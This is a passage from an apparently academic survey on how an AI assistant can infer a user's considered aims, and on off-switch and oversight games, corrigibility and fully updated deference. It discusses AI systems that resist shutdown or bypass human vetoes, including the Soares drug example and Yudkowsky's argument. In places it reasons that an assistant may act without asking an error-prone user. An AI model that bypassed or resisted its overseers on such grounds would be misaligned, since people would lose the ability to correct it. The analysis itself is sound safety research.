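|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to stop (*q* = 0.75, *p* = 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
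| Harder to stop (*q* = 0.75, *p* = 0.5) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Very hard to stop (*q* = 0.75, *p* = 0.8) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer (*q* = 0.875, *p* = 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

An evening of eight videos can be excellent or worthless, and a service that measures only session length can't distinguish the two. If *p* rose above 0.8, Ana would expect to be worse off for opening the service and would stop using it. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a service can vary only *p* and picks the value that gives the longest sessions, its user gets a net value of exactly zero. This happens even if the service's designers want only to please her and take long sessions as a sign that she is pleased.

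They suggest short surveys after a session. If ratings rise with session length and then start to fall, the videos are probably good but too hard to stop watching. In their model, the forward-looking self's preferences count as the real ones. This is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, they liked the ranking's choices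 very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking kept people on the site for longer. The gap between engagement and stated preferences was therefore modest and appeared mainly in politics.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by the users' answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but it was less hostile mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and it is unclear whether readers would endorse that on reflection. Answering yes, no or indifferent to about twenty tweets in a row takes little reflection, and the researchers could not rule out fatigue.

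### Instructions or past choices

The simplest way to ask people what they want is to let them write instructions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote in a survey about how an AI model should behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and the researchers treat them as "top of mind" rather than deeply reflective. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people requested, at 49%, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. An assistant told to "be truthful" still has to find out which of these the person meant.

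In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how well an AI could predict people's choices from written instructions and from examples of their earlier choices. Each of 267 adults in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only a participant's choices, and another received only the instructions. Both then predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because their bonuses could depend on what the agents chose.

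The model was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, 71% with her instructions and 74% with her choices. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to reveal inconsistencies like Savage's, but not if they came from easy pairs. Participants also picked which agent should act for them. When one agent was more accurate than the other, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

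People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent using that description was right 73% of the time. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' instructions averaged only 239. So a written description can contain nearly all the information in the choices, but most people leave a lot out.

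Ellis and Huang scored the agents on predicting what participants chose next, not on finding their considered aims. An agent working for Savage would have earned credit for predicting the preference he later called an error. The difference between predicted choices and considered aims could be much larger for Ana. Her record predicts another late night much better than a note saying "help me get to bed" does, but the note may be closer to what she wants. Ellis and Huang mention that a person's true preferences may be unclear when impatience makes her choices differ from her words.

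An assistant could learn details from Ana's choices that she would never think to write down, and use her instructions to decide which choices to discount. It would then need a rule for when the two conflict. When the two sources pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time, so which source takes priority depends partly on the model.

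### A conversation that becomes a reward model

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that turns a guided conversation into a reward model for one person. The user starts with a value, such as respect. The system groups similar recordings of an agent's behaviour and shows her the most typical one from each group. She says whether the agent was respectful, and why. A language model then proposes features she may be judging by and others she might consider, and she responds to both. If this changes her mind, she judges the recordings again.

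Once her view is stable, the system searches a second set of recordings for the one it is least sure about. Its measure of uncertainty is

1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

which is highest when both labels are equally likely. It asks her about that recording, adds her explanation to the conversation, and repeats the search until its uncertainty is low enough. The finished reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and labels new behaviour as respectful or disrespectful. Nobody has to retrain the model, because everything it knows about her is in the text.

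Blair and colleagues ran two studies at the University of Waterloo, using GPT-3.5 and limiting each person to one round of each loop. In one, 21 participants judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards behaved respectfully. In the other, nine participants decided whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident. All participants then labelled 50 cases to test the reward models. The researchers mainly compared their system with a similar one that collected explained examples but had no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person.

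| Method | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The version with reflective dialogue did better than the version without it in both studies, although the evidence from the driving study is weak because it had only nine participants. Participants disagreed a lot about respect, so pooling their labels produced a model no better than chance. Participants agreed more about driving, where ordinary labelling worked much better than conversation.

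The conversation needed only four to six examples, but in the driving study it took over 18 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 cases took under 12. At that rate, 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes, and they gave a more accurate model than the conversation did. GPT-3.5 is very old by now, and a current language model would probably get more out of the same conversation.

It is harder to say whether reflection brought participants closer to their considered aims. They labelled the test cases after the conversation, and some said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Part of the improvement may therefore come from people adopting a definition that the system had suggested and then applied. Only seven of the 21 participants in the respect study, and one of the nine in the driving study, revised their first judgements, so the dialogue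 may mainly have helped most people explain a view they already held.

### Interviews about values

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* describes interviews about the reasons behind people's choices. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what a person pays attention to when she makes a certain kind of choice. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires for it. It then removes considerations that are only means to something else and writes the rest on a "values card", which she can edit.

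In such an interview, Ana might begin by saying that sleep is important. If asked what she notices on a good evening, she might say that she picked the film herself and stopped when it ended. That answer would be more useful to an assistant than a preferred bedtime. For instance, the assistant could turn off autoplay and let her decide when to go to bed.

The researchers tried the method on 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant discussed how a chatbot should answer one of three contentious questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a values card. After the researchers merged duplicates, 85 values remained.

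Participants also read short stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed that the person had, the researchers linked the first value to the second, which produced a map with 100 links. At the end, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place on the map.

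Those are high figures for such divisive questions, but they measure satisfaction with the process. The stories are a particular weakness, because the researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations. A further study could also include a story for the opposite change. If people approved of both stories, their approval would show little about which value they found wiser. The map also shows the majority's view, so an assistant could use it to suggest values to Ana but shouldn't assume she shares them.

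### Reasons invented afterwards

Interviews and dialogues both depend on people knowing why they chose something. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by asking 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the other answer instead. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the answer they had rejected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

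People notice more when they care about the subject. Wu cites earlier experiments in which participants caught between a third and a half of swaps involving their moral and political attitudes, compared with 9% in Wu's own study. Ana would probably notice if her assistant reported that she had decided to leave her chess league. But silence isn't reliable evidence of agreement. Nine of Wu's participants described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, although they hadn't objected to any swap at the time.

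Invented reasons can also affect later choices. In other experiments Wu describes, secretly reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote. So if an assistant misremembers what Ana said on Sunday and asks her to elaborate, it might give her a new preference and record it as one she already had. Wu recommends having people state their criteria before they choose, and checking their answers for consistency. The assistant could also show Ana her exact words rather than a summary.

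### Reasons the model supplied

A language model can influence people's answers even when it is instructed to stay neutral. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. The researchers told the models to act as thinking partners, without recommending a decision or promoting any value. Participants who had talked to a model still gave more weight than the readers did to personal interests such as achievement, and less to their relations with others. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had nearly disappeared by the next task.

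A system that records someone's values right after such a conversation will wrongly treat part of this temporary shift as her considered aims. Asking her whether she liked the conversation won't reveal the shift, because participants' opinions of the models did not predict how far their values had moved.

The choice of questions also matters. Edelman and colleagues point out that a system could ask about endless comparisons, so choosing among them requires some theory of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, an interviewer has to know that choices between honesty and kindness are relevant. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents (2026)* uses simulations to study how language models' own preferences about what to find out shape an interview. The simulations leave out the wording of the questions, so careful wording would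 not remove this influence.

Suggestions are still useful because the assistant may think of a reason that Ana would not have mentioned. But it should treat her agreement as weaker evidence than a reason she raised herself. Suppose it suggests that the late hours are the only ones she has to herself. If people agree with such a suggestion 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it isn't, her agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by only 1.5. If people mention it unprompted 30% of the time when it is true and 3% when it isn't, her bringing it up unprompted multiplies those odds by 10.

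Open questions alone would miss the true reason 70% of the time in this example, so the assistant could ask them first and then suggest possible reasons. It should also record who raised each reason. Blair and colleagues' system passes the whole conversation, including its own suggestions, to the reward model and relies on the language model to distinguish those suggestions from reasons the person raised.

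### Asking again later

If reflection helps people find out what they want, their answers should probably become more stable. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs had this effect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how stable moral judgements are when nobody guides the reflection. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They saw six of the cases repeatedly, within and across sessions, over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to a repeated case about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved difficult trade-offs.

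People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty. People with unsettled views may take longer, so this doesn't show that thinking made them less consistent. A direct test would randomly assign people to answer quickly or after guided reflection, and ask both groups again weeks later.

The changes are also hard to interpret. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or just got tired of reading. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and recommend asking people for their reasons. But repeated questioning can leave few usable participants. Of the 1,410 people who took part, only 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks.

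Stable answers can still be wrong, since someone can repeat the same mistake or the same borrowed reason for years. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values, with effects still detectable four weeks later. For Ana, a reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to ask again after a couple of weeks about the few answers that affect what it does. It should raise her commitments in a different order and not remind her of her earlier answers. If she gives the same answer for reasons she raised herself, the assistant can rely on it more. If she now prefers the other plan, the assistant should keep both possibilities open and let her choose on the night.

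## When a system has reason to defer to a human

If Ana is to choose on the night, her assistant needs a reason to leave the decision with her even when it ranks one answer above the others. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives such a reason without adding a separate rule of obedience. A system that is built to serve a person's aims but is uncertain what they are can, in expectation, serve them better by letting that person stop it.

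### Why a veto is worth having

Suppose the assistant is considering locking the videos until morning. It gives a probability of 0.8 that the lock fits Ana's considered aims and is worth 10 to her. With probability 0.2, the lock ruins an evening she would have endorsed, such as the live final, and is worth −20. The assistant can lock the videos at once, propose the lock and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. If *U* is what the lock is worth to her, the payoffs are:

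| Assistant's move | Ana lets it go ahead | Ana presses the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Locks at once | *U* | *U* |
| Proposes the lock and waits | *U* | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, but only Ana knows *U*. Locking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Ana judges perfectly, she allows the lock when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

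In general, let π(*U*) be the chance that she allows an action worth *U*. The incentive to ask is the value of asking minus the value of the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

For a perfect judge, Δ is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (8 here) and the expected loss from the bad ones (4 here). Neither can be negative, so asking a perfect judge never leaves the assistant worse off, and it helps whenever the assistant thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible. An assistant that was 99% sure of the lock would still gain 0.2 by asking.

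Ana's veto is useful because it depends on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random on half of all nights, she would stop good and bad locks alike, and asking her would be worth only 2. A robot that models her hand on the switch as a random event, like lightning, has the same good reason to disable the switch as it has to protect itself from lightning. A robot that is certain of *U* also has nothing to learn from her. It is indifferent between asking a perfect judge and acting without asking, and it would rather bypass anyone who might make a mistake.

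### Judges who make mistakes

Now suppose Ana gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the lock is good or bad. Asking is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

which beats acting only while *e* is below one third. For an action that gains *G* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability *q*, and that looks worth taking on average, asking is better than acting when

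*e* < *qL* / (*pG* + *qL*)

The limit on the person's error rate falls as the assistant becomes more confident. At 99% confidence it is about 2%, so someone who is right 97 times in 100 is no longer worth asking. If the action looks bad on average, the alternative to asking is switching off, and *pG* replaces *qL* in the numerator. The limit never exceeds one half, so the assistant never has a reason to ask someone who does no better than chance.

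Equal error rates are a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed a noisily rational person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β*U*)), where a larger β again means a more reliable person. With β at 0.1, Ana would reject a good lock 27% of the time and allow a bad one 12% of the time, and asking would be worth 5.4. With β at 0.05, those error rates would rise to 38% and 27%, and asking would be worth 3.9, slightly less than acting.

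They also worked out the case in which the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here *C* is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done by itself, and π′ is how quickly her chance of allowing an action rises with its value. The last term is the value that would be lost if she overruled the robot at random. The term before it is the benefit of her choices tracking *U*, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. With a mean of 4, asking a perfect judge adds 3.1 when the standard deviation is 12, as in Ana's example, and 0.9 when it is 6.

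The formula can favour not asking the human, and sometimes that is clearly right. For example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Making it permanently unsure to keep it deferential made it more likely to ask but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

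Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both the bell curve and the noisily rational person. Since the human has only two options, any kind of irrationality comes down to a probability of picking the worse one, which may be different for good and bad actions. Five numbers then settle what the robot should do: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and how reliable the person is in each case. If she blocks good actions with probability *a* and allows bad ones with probability *b*, asking is worth *pG*(1 − *a*) − *qLb*. For the lock, where acting is worth 4, this gives:

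| Kind of judge | Blocks a good lock | Allows a bad lock | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Usually right | 10% | 10% | 6.8 |
| Approves nearly everything | 0% | 90% | 4.4 |
| Overcautious | 60% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 2 |

A judge who approves nearly every lock is still worth asking, because the few she rejects are always bad. An overcautious judge never approves a bad lock, but she rejects too many good ones.

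The overcautious row is a problem for two-stage oversight. At half past eleven, with a video in front of her, Ana might refuse a lock on 80% of the nights when she would endorse it on reflection. Asking her then would be worth at most 1.6, so the assistant should lock the videos without asking. The inference stage needs a model of Ana's weaknesses to interpret her late nights, and the same model gives the assistant a reason to bypass her. Asking at breakfast, when she is less likely to give in, would be much better, if the decision can be made that early.

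### Hearing an answer and obeying it

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how small a chance of error can remove a system's reason to defer. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. In the second case, asking adds only 0.5, and a chance of about 1.2% that her answer is misleading is enough to cancel that gain. Her answer could mislead Rob because he mishears it, or because she is lying to him or to herself.

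Neth also distinguishes deferring to a person from learning from them. When 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Ana's case works the same way. If she errs 40% of the time and vetoes the lock, the chance that the lock is good falls from 80% to 73%, but its expected value is still 1.8, so an assistant that was free to overrule her would go ahead.

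Asking Ana stops being worthwhile at exactly the error rate where her veto stops changing the assistant's mind, which is one third. Below that rate, the assistant asks, and after a veto it expects the lock to do more harm than good on average. Above it, the assistant would rather not ask, so Ana loses her veto. The off-switch game therefore never gives the assistant a reason to accept a decision that it still thinks is wrong after hearing it, and deference requires accepting such decisions.

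One reply is that a well-informed system should sometimes ignore a bad answer. Neth accepts that this can be reasonable if the system's prior is reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function. If people can give misleading answers, designers need the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard to specify. The result also assumes a system that maximises expected value and is certain to update correctly. A system that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information altogether because it could be misleading.

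*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead builds deference from a small set of separate utilities, so that a system's reason to defer does not depend on uncertainty about what the person wants.

### The price of asking

The calculation so far leaves out the time and annoyance of answering Ana's robot. If these lower the value of each question by *c*, asking about the lock is worth 8 − 12*e* − *c*. When Ana errs 10% of the time, asking beats acting without asking only if *c* is below 2.8. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that would be very safe but nearly useless, because it asks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. A robot that takes the burden of its questions into account will sometimes act without asking, even when it is not sure.

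Designers of current assistants face the same trade-off. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) models a conversation as an assistance game and lets users set penalties for reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. But a system that asks for clarification still makes the decision itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule for when the system should hand the decision to an expert instead, which is when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. Handing over is most useful before the system commits itself and may become less useful as side effects accumulate. For example, asking Ana about cancelling her chess league place is far more useful before the assistant sends the message.

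Freedman and Gleave also considered repeated rounds. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other 1. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to find something better, so it stays on and proposes the other action. Saying "shut down" was the human's only way to reject an action, so the robot treated it as just a rejection of that action. Giving her a third reply, "wait", solves this case. If she could have said "wait" and still chose shutdown, a robot that trusts her judgement has no reason to stay on.

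Her mistakes are harder to deal with over many rounds, since people judge long plans less reliably than single actions. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but it would then ask far more often, and the burden of answering would grow with the number of steps. Freedman and Gleave were somewhat reassured by how their robots failed. Most of them paused or looked for more information, and they were unlikely to carry out the plan that had prompted the shutdown order. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating openness to correction as a matter of degree. That seems sensible for mugs and cushions, but the failures have been shown to be mild only in a few toy examples.

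### Play or ask, trust or oversee

In practice, the human also has to decide when to pay attention. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model this decision and the system's decision to defer over many steps. They leave a trained system unchanged and add a control layer. At each step, the system proposes an action, and the control layer chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

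| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| System plays | the proposed action happens | the proposed action happens |
| System asks | the proposed action happens | she may keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

The human cannot intervene when the system acts without asking. Overman and Bayati deliberately left out this option to isolate the system's own reasons for asking. The off-switch game is the special case of their model with one step, a human who always oversees, and no replacement actions.

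They proved that, under two conditions, more autonomy cannot hurt the human. One condition is that the game has a shared function Φ, called a potential, such that

system's value = Φ + a part that its own choices cannot affect

human's value = Φ + a part that her own choices cannot affect

Suppose the system switches from asking to playing in one situation and is better off. Its separate part has not changed, so Φ must have risen. The human gains the same rise in Φ, plus or minus any change in her own separate part. Under the other condition, called the ask-burden assumption, her separate part does not fall when the system asks less, so the switch cannot leave her worse off.

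For example, suppose Φ rises by 2 when the assistant stops asking Ana about the lock. If the question was a nuisance, worth −1 to her, she gains 3. But if she valued being consulted at 3, she loses 1 while the assistant gains 2. The ask-burden assumption rules out the second case, although many people like to be consulted about their own lives.

A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the system and the human the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, since anything that raises one value raises the other, and the hard part is making sure that the shared reward is really the human's. Overman and Bayati also bound the damage when the rewards differ slightly. If each side has a private component of at most κ per step, and γ is the discount factor, a move towards autonomy that helps the system can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.5, that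 is 200. In one of their tests, the penalty for stepping into lava was 50, so a bound of 200 would permit several such steps.

The tests went better than the bound suggests. In a grid world, a robot had learned an efficient route before the researchers put lava across it. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way, so her corrections were random safe moves. Both sides learned by trial and error from a shared reward that penalised lava heavily and asking and overseeing slightly. Entries into lava fell from about 15% to zero, and each side intervened on 28% of steps. When the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking, the robot asked on about 40% of steps and the human oversaw about 32%, and the robot still did not enter the lava.

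The other test used 144 tasks for office and household assistants, with a 30-billion-parameter language model in each role. In one task, a host wants a smart lock to admit the guests invited by email to that evening's party. The request doesn't make clear which emails count as invitations or when the guests' access should end. The designers scored always playing in this task at −32, always asking at about −18, and asking only at those two points at about +21. After training, the system asked at 99% of risky steps and 4% of safe ones, and the model in the human's role oversaw at nearly the same rates.

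This shows that two models can learn to coordinate their checks. It is weaker evidence about supervision by people, since no people took part. The descriptions of risky steps also stated what was missing, such as the end time, and the models already intervened at about 85% of those steps when training began. A shared reward that penalises unsafe actions also requires somebody to say which actions are unsafe, and Ana's assistant is supposed to learn much of that in the inference stage.

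### When each side knows something

In the off-switch game, only the human knows what matters. But a robot often knows things about its proposal that the human cannot see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the play, ask, trust and oversee choices, but only the human knows her reward function and only the AI knows how good its proposal is.

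In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to snatch an item from a high shelf. If the rack is sound, the grasp is worth 430 on average to the floor operator. If a shelf bracket is giving way, it is worth −840, because the stack will probably topple into the aisle. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing. The operator can't see the sensor readings and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so to her the grasp is worth

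0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and she would let it go ahead. She would want to stop it only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%.

Suppose she treats a request for oversight as routine. The request doesn't change her estimate, so she trusts the robot even when it asks. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and achieves nothing, so the robot doesn't ask. The stack falls even though both want the same thing and each responds sensibly to the other.

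If instead they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer from a request that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot puts the chance that she minds accidents that much at one half, so asking is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 more than going ahead. Asking would be worthwhile as long as that chance was above 12%, however rare hazards were. But this works only if the robot does not ask when the rack is sound. If it asked before every grasp, she would be back at 30% and would allow them all. An assistant that asks Ana about the videos every night has the same problem on the one night when it knows that her first meeting has moved to seven.

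Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from the accidents, which works but topples many stacks. Alternatively, the robot can ask whenever there is a hazard, even though she ignores the first request, so that she takes the next one seriously. Tong proved that asking at every hazard is better than never asking if the chance that she minds accidents is above the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.9 raises the threshold from 12% to about 13%. Two problems remain open: how best to combine asking with learning from experience, and how to handle cases where one action changes the situation for the next.

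Private information can make a robot more willing to ask, but it can also lead even a robot with the right aims to resist shutdown. Overman and Bayati cite a partially observable version of the off-switch game in which this happens.

### Approval, correction and shutdown

These models give the human different combinations of three powers: approving a proposal, replacing it with another action, and shutting the system down.

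| Model | What she can do when asked | What shutdown means |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | approve or shut down | the game ends with a payoff of 0 |
| Freedman and Gleave's version with "wait" | approve, reject or order a shutdown | the robot ends the game, if it obeys |
| Oversight Game | approve, replace the action or shut down | permanent |
| Tong's version | approve, replace the action or stop it | applies to that round only |

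In all of them, the system decides whether she gets a say, because she can act only after it asks. In most ordinary supervision, people can step in without being asked, as Ana does when she restarts a video or a manager does when she sees something going wrong. Engineers can build an override that works at any time, which is a good reason not to rely on incentives alone. Incentives still matter when there is an override, because a system with a reason to avoid correction also has a reason to interfere with the override.

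The system also can't explain itself to the operator. If it could tell her about the broken bracket, and she believed it, that would help her more than any protocol about when to ask. She can't explain a veto either, so the system can't distinguish "not tonight, the final is on" from "never do this again".

These models also assume that each question carries a fixed penalty and that Ana's answers don't get worse as she tires. If her error rate rises from 10% on the first question of the evening to 40% on the twentieth, the assistant should save its questions for the decisions that matter most. Real supervision also often involves several people, who may disagree about whether to press the switch, and it includes checking afterwards and undoing what went wrong.

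Most importantly, these games assume that the human knows what she wants, even if she sometimes chooses wrongly. The error rate *e* is the chance that her answer departs from her considered aims, so it has a definite value only if she has definite aims. If Ana could reflect carefully and settle on either of her two plans, her answer at eleven o'clock might be neither right nor wrong. If an assistant calculates *e* for such a question and decides not to ask her because *e* is too high, it has counted one of her reasonable answers as a mistake.

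## How learning can weaken deference

The more an assistant learns about Ana, the less it expects to gain by asking her. Suppose that after a year of evenings it puts the chance that locking her videos does harm at 2%, down from 20%. The lock is still worth 10 to her if it fits her considered aims and −20 if it does not, so asking now beats acting only if her error rate is below

(0.02 × 20) / (0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 20) = 0.4 / 10.2 ≈ 3.9%

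If Ana errs 10% of the time, as she did at the start, she has lost her veto without becoming any less reliable.

| Chance that the lock does harm | Error rate below which asking is better | Gain from asking Ana, who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| 2% | 3.9% | −0.62 |

If the 2% is right, this does no harm. Asking every night would leave Ana slightly worse off, because she would refuse more good locks than bad ones. But suppose the assistant has never considered that the late hours are her only time alone, and the lock in fact harms her on 60% of nights. Locking without asking then loses her 8 a night on average, whereas asking would gain her 2.4.

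One refusal from her would not change the assistant's decision. The assistant estimates that 84% of her refusals are mistakes and that the lock is still worth 5.3 on average after she refuses it once. A second refusal of the same lock would change the decision if the assistant treated her mistakes as independent, but an assistant that has stopped asking gets fewer refusals to learn from.

A designer could compare the two cases and keep the question if there was more than about a 6% chance that the estimate was that badly wrong. The assistant can't easily do the same, because its 2% estimate should already include all its doubts.

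### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky described the general form of this difficulty, the problem of fully updated deference, in the online article *updated deference*. He was criticising the idea that a system will let people switch it off if it is unsure of its goal and believes they know more about the goal than it does.

Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to Ana wanting sleep, time alone or company. An evening planned around the right one is worth 9 to her, and an evening planned around a wrong one is worth nothing. If the assistant guesses, she gets 3 on average. If it switches itself off, she plans her own evenings imperfectly and gets 6. If these were its only options, it would have a good reason to let her switch it off. But it could also stay on, watch her until it has learned which she wants, and then plan evenings worth 9. Since 9 is more than 6, it has a reason to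 resist being switched off. A capable system can foresee that it will learn the answer, so it may resist from the beginning, while it is still very unsure.

This would be tolerable if the answer it eventually reached were right. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an example where the answer is wrong. Programmers tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by expressing their own dissatisfaction. The system sets out to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. When the programmers try to turn it off so that it stops drugging people, it resists, because it was uncertain only about which drug to use, not about whether to maximise satisfaction.

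Yudkowsky considered several ways to rescue the idea, such as making the system believe that watching people will never show it which goal is right. That belief conflicts with the system's only reason for accepting being switched off, which is that people tend to pursue the right goal. If they do, watching them is informative. If people instead did things that were fairly good under every remaining goal, their behaviour would be acceptable but uninformative, and the system could probably find something even better under all of those goals. And if no evidence could ever settle which goal is right, the system would eventually stop looking and pursue the average of the remaining goals as if it were a fixed goal.

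Yudkowsky wanted a system that could believe its own reasoning would turn out wrong, even after accounting for that belief. He compared this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but Yudkowsky offered the idea only as a direction for research.

Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley works on assistance games, replied to the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He thought it depended on a system being certain of something false, which should never happen. A well-designed system starts from a weak prior, one that rules out very little, and converges gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. People might also object to the system staying on to keep watching, for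 example if the machine is blocking a railway line, so it has a reason to ask about that too. And if the prior did exclude the true goal but allowed one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit.

Yudkowsky answered that a system stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expected that a system following any rule people currently know how to write would settle on values far from human ones, however much evidence it collected.

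According to Astral Codex Ten, the two men disagree about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems suggest that it could, because even unlimited data about behaviour will not correct a wrong assumption about how people choose. Russell's reply works well for errors about what Ana values, provided that the truth is among the candidates, but it doesn't help much with errors about how she chooses, because a broader list of values doesn't correct them. His 99.9% is also a reason to expect good service rather than deference, since a system that nearly knows what Ana wants would have little reason to let her stop it.

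### A plus sign in place of a minus

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows with a small game that a single programming error can remove the incentive to defer. A robot chooses between a safe option, worth 1 to a person, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes her preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She knows θ and recommends an option.

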